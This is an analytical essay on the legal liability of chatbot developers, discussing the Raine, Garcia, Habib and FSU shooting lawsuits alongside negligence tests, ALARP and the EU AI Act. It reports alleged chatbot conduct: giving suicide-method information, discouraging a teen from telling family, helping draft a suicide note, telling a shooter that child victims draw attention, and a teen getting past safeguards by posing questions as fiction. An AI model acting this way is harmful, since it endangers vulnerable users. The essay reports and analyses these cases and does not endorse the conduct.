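A developer isn't necessarily at fault for a failure it could have prevented. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 weak spots and the developer's staff have time to fix 1,000. Any failure from the other 9,000 could have been prevented, because the staff could have chosen to fix that weak spot instead. It is fairer to ask whether that weak spot should have been among the first 1,000 because the request was likely, the possible harm grave and the repair quick. Hindsight distorts the answer, because a prompt seems easier to foresee after it has led to a death.

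Some failures are much harder to anticipate because the danger lies in a purpose that the user hasn't stated. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI over the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, which she says "failed to connect the dots". OpenAI has answered in a Florida suit over the shooting that it couldn't have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is reasonable for answers to innocent-looking factual questions. It is weaker for another answer, described in the widow's complaint and in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. ChatGPT allegedly told him that a shooting draws more attention if children are among the victims.

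### Stricter limits, withdrawal or reasonable care

Developers usually defend their choices by pointing to the product's other users. On 20 January 2026 Elon Musk warned people on X not to use ChatGPT and shared an article linking it to nine deaths. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Musk sometimes complained that ChatGPT was too restrictive and now claimed it was too relaxed. He wrote that almost a billion people use ChatGPT and some may be in "very fragile mental states". OpenAI had to protect them while letting all its users benefit, which he called "genuinely hard", according to TechRadar's *It is genuinely hard; we need to protect vulnerable users*. He added that Tesla's Autopilot had seemed to him far from safe to release.

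Altman's remark about Tesla responds to Musk, but not to the families. His main point is stronger, and some arithmetic supports it. In late 2025, about 1.2 million people a week, or 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, reportedly expressed suicidal thoughts or plans to it. A monitor that recognised 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and 8 million by mistake, so roughly seven out of eight alarms would be false.

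The harm a false alarm does depends on the response. Showing a crisis line to someone who doesn't need it does very little harm, ending the conversation does more, and calling the police could be traumatic. The trade-off therefore justifies mild responses in doubtful cases and stronger ones when the warning signs accumulate, but it doesn't justify doing nothing. Altman's argument also doesn't apply to measures that place almost no burden on other users, or to dangers that the company's systems have already detected in a particular account.

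Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of large language models, agrees that perfect safety is impossible but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Trump asks the impossible of Anthropic*, about the Fable 5 dispute, he sided with the security experts on language models and said the problem affected all generative AI, not just one company. He and Katie Conrad had argued in January 2024 that guardrails must be neither too restrictive nor too permissive, and that none had achieved this. He thinks the options are to "curtail LLMs until we find a better technology" or to live with the consequences.

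Marcus's argument exposes a weakness in the developers' excuse, because they chose to offer one program to everyone for every purpose. An engineer who says that no bridge across a certain marsh can be made safe has given a reason not to build there. But to support his conclusion, Marcus would need to compare the harm chatbots do with the help people would lose, and he doesn't do so in the post. Withdrawing chatbots also wouldn't remove the models that people have already downloaded.

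A company can restrict a chatbot without withdrawing it entirely. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, want restrictions on children's access to ChatGPT until someone independent has verified its safety. A company could also stop offering medication schedules or romantic role-play and keep everything else.

A position between Altman's and Marcus's is that developers should take reasonable care, watch for trouble and repair faults quickly. In the Habib case, the family alleges that on 30 March Mathias asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that OpenAI alerted neither his parents nor the authorities, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). He died 23 days later. If this is accurate, OpenAI needed a way to notice the conversation and respond within three weeks, which didn't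 require predicting it in testing.

Monitoring has drawbacks as well. Companies must examine private conversations, some alarms will be false, and a few teenagers are in danger from the parents who would be alerted. Fixing a fault quickly also helps only later users. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, the day after Wan's reported death. The best reply is that other approaches have drawbacks too, and that this one can improve with experience. Its main difficulty is defining "reasonable", which judges have been trying to do for a long time.

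### When a dangerous design is defective

In American law, an injured person can usually sue a manufacturer for negligence, which means a lack of reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand put the idea into algebra in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. A precaution is required if:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it, and L the loss if the accident happens. For a chatbot, B includes the value that users lose when it refuses harmless requests. Strictly, P × L should count only the harm that the precaution would prevent. Suppose a safeguard would cost $8 million a year in running costs and lost usefulness, and would prevent an average of $5 million in harm a year. Under Hand's formula, the developer may leave it out, but would be negligent to do so if it cost only $3 million a year.

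Strict product liability doesn't require proof of carelessness. The injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Courts use two main tests for defects of design:

- **Consumer expectations:** the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or foreseeable way.
- **Reasonable alternative design:** a different design would have reduced a foreseeable risk at an acceptable cost, and without it the product isn't reasonably safe.

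California, where families have brought many of the ChatGPT cases, allows either route. Since a 1978 decision about a loader that tipped over, its courts have also required the manufacturer to prove that a design's benefits outweigh its risks once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury. The jury may consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, how much it would have cost, and how much less useful it would have made the product.

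Neither test requires perfect safety, so a developer gains little by proving that it is unattainable. A knife isn't defective for being sharp, because a knife that couldn't cut anyone would be useless. But a folding knife whose blade closes on the user's fingers may well be defective if a cheap lock would have prevented it.

The legal doctrine of "unavoidably unsafe" products looks more promising for developers. In 1965 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, described these as products that nobody yet knows how to make safe for their ordinary use. Its example was the rabies vaccine, which sometimes did serious damage but protected people against a terrible death. Such a product isn't defective if the maker prepares it properly and gives proper warnings. Courts have mostly limited this rule to medicines, vaccines and medical devices.

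A developer could argue that a chatbot is like the vaccine. The comparison works best for new jailbreaks, if Millière is right that they exploit the ability to learn from a prompt, which also makes chatbots useful. It fits Wan's request poorly, because OpenAI could presumably have changed how ChatGPT responds to questions about stopping medication without making it worse at recipes or computer code, whereas a chemist often can't remove a side effect without changing the drug. For the argument to work, the danger that caused the harm, and not just some other danger, has to be unavoidable in that particular product and use.

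A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn. In California this duty generally covers risks that the maker knew of or could have known from the science of the time. "No chatbot is perfect" is a weak warning because it doesn't tell anyone what to do differently. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards may weaken during long conversations, and a parent could act on that information. But that kind of admission makes later failures easier to foresee. A warning usually isn't an adequate substitute for a safer design that is reasonably available.

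### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia brought the first of the two best-known cases. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide earlier that year after forming an attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. Garcia alleged that the service presented its chatbot as a friend, a romantic partner and a psychotherapist. Her lawyers said the service had few, if any, ways to protect him or alert an adult, according to Legal Reader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026).

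These allegations suggest alternative designs, including alerts to parents, time limits for minors and a ban on sexual role-play with children. Once the company knows a user's age, ordinary code can enforce a time limit or send a weekly report, whatever the user types. Detecting distress or blocking every romantic reply depends on a classifier or the model itself, so only those measures have the problem of imperfect safeguards. The consumer expectations test is harder to apply because people had little experience of such products. Garcia could still argue that no parent expects an app open to children to pose as a therapist.

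Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covered its chatbot's output. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge rejected this argument and let most of the claims proceed. The claims about defective design and failure to warn survived, but the case left open whether a chatbot is legally a "product", according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. At that stage a judge considers whether the plaintiff would have a case if the allegations were true, so the ruling didn't establish that the design was defective.

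No court will now decide that in Garcia's case, because Character Technologies and Google, which she had also sued because of its ties to the company, agreed to settle in January 2026. The judge dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported that the companies were also settling suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the court documents disclosed no terms. Companies settle for many reasons, including cost and publicity, so the agreements are not admissions of fault.

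### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, in April of that year. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* includes claims of defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him write a suicide note.

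The Raines' most important allegations about whether the harm was preventable concern what OpenAI's own systems had detected. Fortune (2025) reported their claim that these systems detected how serious the conversations were, but OpenAI let the conversations continue because it put engagement first. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* describes a tenfold increase in self-harm flags on Adam's account. The centre advised the family's lawyers, so this is the plaintiffs' version. The Raines also allege that OpenAI had removed a protocol that ended conversations when its monitoring detected suicidal thoughts or planning.

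If a jury accepts this, the number of possible prompts becomes almost irrelevant, because the classifier had already picked out the dangerous conversation and OpenAI had used the alternative design before. OpenAI could still argue that abruptly ending a conversation may leave a suicidal person more isolated, which would make the old protocol worse. Medical experts can give evidence on which response is safer.

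OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in its court filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI has also said that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. The company says Adam got information elsewhere, broke its terms of use and avoided warnings by pretending his questions were about a fictional character.

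The 100 referrals support both sides, because they show that ChatGPT often responded as OpenAI intended but also suggest that it detected a danger more than 100 times. One referral may be enough for someone who asks a single worrying question, but it is less clear that a hundred are enough for someone who keeps coming back.

OpenAI also blames Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product. American manufacturers generally have to allow for foreseeable misuse, and a troubled teenager who claims to be writing a story is easy to foresee. Terms of use that forbid talk of self-harm don't change this much, because the people most likely to break them are the ones the safeguards are meant to protect. A California jury can also reduce damages to reflect the user's share of the fault, so misuse need not decide the whole case.

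Causation seems to be OpenAI's stronger defence. The Raines must show that the failure was a substantial factor in their son's death, and a history of suicidal thoughts makes that harder to prove, though not impossible, because a product can harm someone who was already vulnerable. Neither this defence nor the one about misuse relies on the claim that perfect safety is unattainable.

In February 2026 California grouped the Raine case with about a dozen others in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) so that one court could manage pretrial work. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 lawsuits, and National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted 12. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the Habibs and other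 plaintiffs, announced three more suits that it expected to join the group. The families' claims were still pending on 1 December, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

In the Florida State University cases, OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If courts agree, strict product liability will not apply. Plaintiffs could still sue for negligence but would have to prove a lack of care.

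On 14 October, eight state attorneys general filed separate complaints accusing OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks, as Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) explain in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*. If the states prove this, OpenAI's admissions elsewhere that its safeguards are imperfect may count against it, because they would show that the company knew its advertising overstated ChatGPT's safety. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent investigations would be.

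### Laws that accept some risk

Lawsuits deal with harm that has already happened, while safety regulators have to decide in advance how much risk a company may leave in place. Several legal systems have rules for this that don't assume perfection.

British safety law requires employers to reduce many risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers call the resulting level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal explained the idea in 1949, after a roadway in a coal mine collapsed and killed a miner. The employer must keep reducing the risk until the money, time and trouble of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

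This is stricter than Hand's formula. Roughly, a precaution is required if:

B < g × (the expected harm it prevents)

Here g is a number greater than one that reflects "gross" disproportion. British nuclear regulators have used values from about 2 to 10, depending on who is at risk and how serious the risk is. The safeguard that costs $8 million and prevents $5 million of harm is optional under Hand's formula, but setting g at 3 makes it compulsory, because $8 million is less than three times $5 million. In a prosecution, the employer must also prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

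Britain's Health and Safety Executive also sets rough upper and lower limits for risk. It regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public in most cases, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. It wrote these figures for hazards such as chemical plants. Nobody knows a chatbot's yearly risk to its users well enough to compare it with these limits, and an average over a billion people would hide the much higher risk to a suicidal teenager.

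Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to consider both its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control those that remain and give users the information they need. What the Act calls "residual risk" must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall, but the Act doesn't set a numerical limit. The rule applies only to listed uses such as hiring, credit and education, so a general chatbot isn't automatically covered.

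The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, applies to the most powerful general-purpose models behind chatbots. A company that signs it must define levels of risk in advance, say which are acceptable, and allow a margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that may weaken. The company then compares each model with those levels. If the risk is unacceptable, it must hold back or withdraw the model, or add safeguards until the risk is acceptable.

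This prevents a company from choosing its standard after seeing the results, but the company still sets the standard itself. The chapter concentrates on four large-scale dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. A model could pose an acceptable risk in all four areas and still give one patient a disastrous medication plan. Accepting a small overall risk before release doesn't settle whether the developer should have prevented that plan.

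### Medicines, cars and aircraft

Other industries sell products they know will kill some people, but none relies on that fact alone as an excuse, because regulators impose duties before and after a product goes on sale.

| Product | Before release | After release | Where the comparison with chatbots fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Companies run trials on people, and regulators approve the drug for stated uses | Companies report side effects; regulators can change the label or withdraw the drug | A chatbot has no fixed dose or use, and often no doctor stands between it and the user |
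| Cars | US makers certify that they meet federal standards; European authorities approve each type | Makers must report safety defects and repair them without charge | Drivers need licences, and crash tests cover a fairly stable list of dangers |
| Aircraft | Regulators certify the design, including its critical software | Investigators study accidents, and regulators can order repairs or ground a fleet | Trained crews operate aircraft within set limits, while anyone can type anything into a chatbot |

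Medicine shows why the duties after release matter. In 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. It caused a dangerous bowel blockage in roughly one infant in 10,000. About 10,000 infants had received the vaccine in trials, so researchers could expect to see only about one extra case, too few to tell from chance. Doctors' reports after the launch exposed the problem, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in 1999. The makers of two later vaccines against the virus each ran trials with more than 60,000 infants.

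The manufacturer had a fair excuse for not measuring such a rare effect in its first trials, but it would have had no excuse for ignoring later reports. Chatbot developers are in a similar position with failures that appear only among hundreds of millions of users, except that these failures don't occur at a steady biological rate.

Aviation regulators can act even when nearly every flight is safe. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, authorities around the world grounded the aircraft. In both crashes, flight-control software had relied on a faulty reading from one sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. American regulators kept the fleet grounded for about 20 months while Boeing changed the software and pilots' training. Aircraft can't be made perfectly safe either, but this danger had a known cause and a remedy.

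A chatbot's failures can rarely be diagnosed so neatly. Engineers could trace the 737's behaviour to particular instructions in the code, whereas a chatbot's harmful answer comes from billions of learned numbers. Shutting a chatbot down completely can also do harm. An airline can put passengers on another aircraft during a grounding, but someone who depends on a chatbot to read letters aloud or translate at a clinic may not have an equally good substitute.

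In other ways, repair should be easier for chatbots. A developer can add a filter for every user within hours, without a physical recall. The company's servers may also hold a record of the whole conversation, which investigators could use like an aircraft's flight recorder. Aviation investigators publish what they learn from those recorders so that other manufacturers can avoid the same fault. The Raines found their son's conversations on his phone and had to sue OpenAI to hold it accountable for them.
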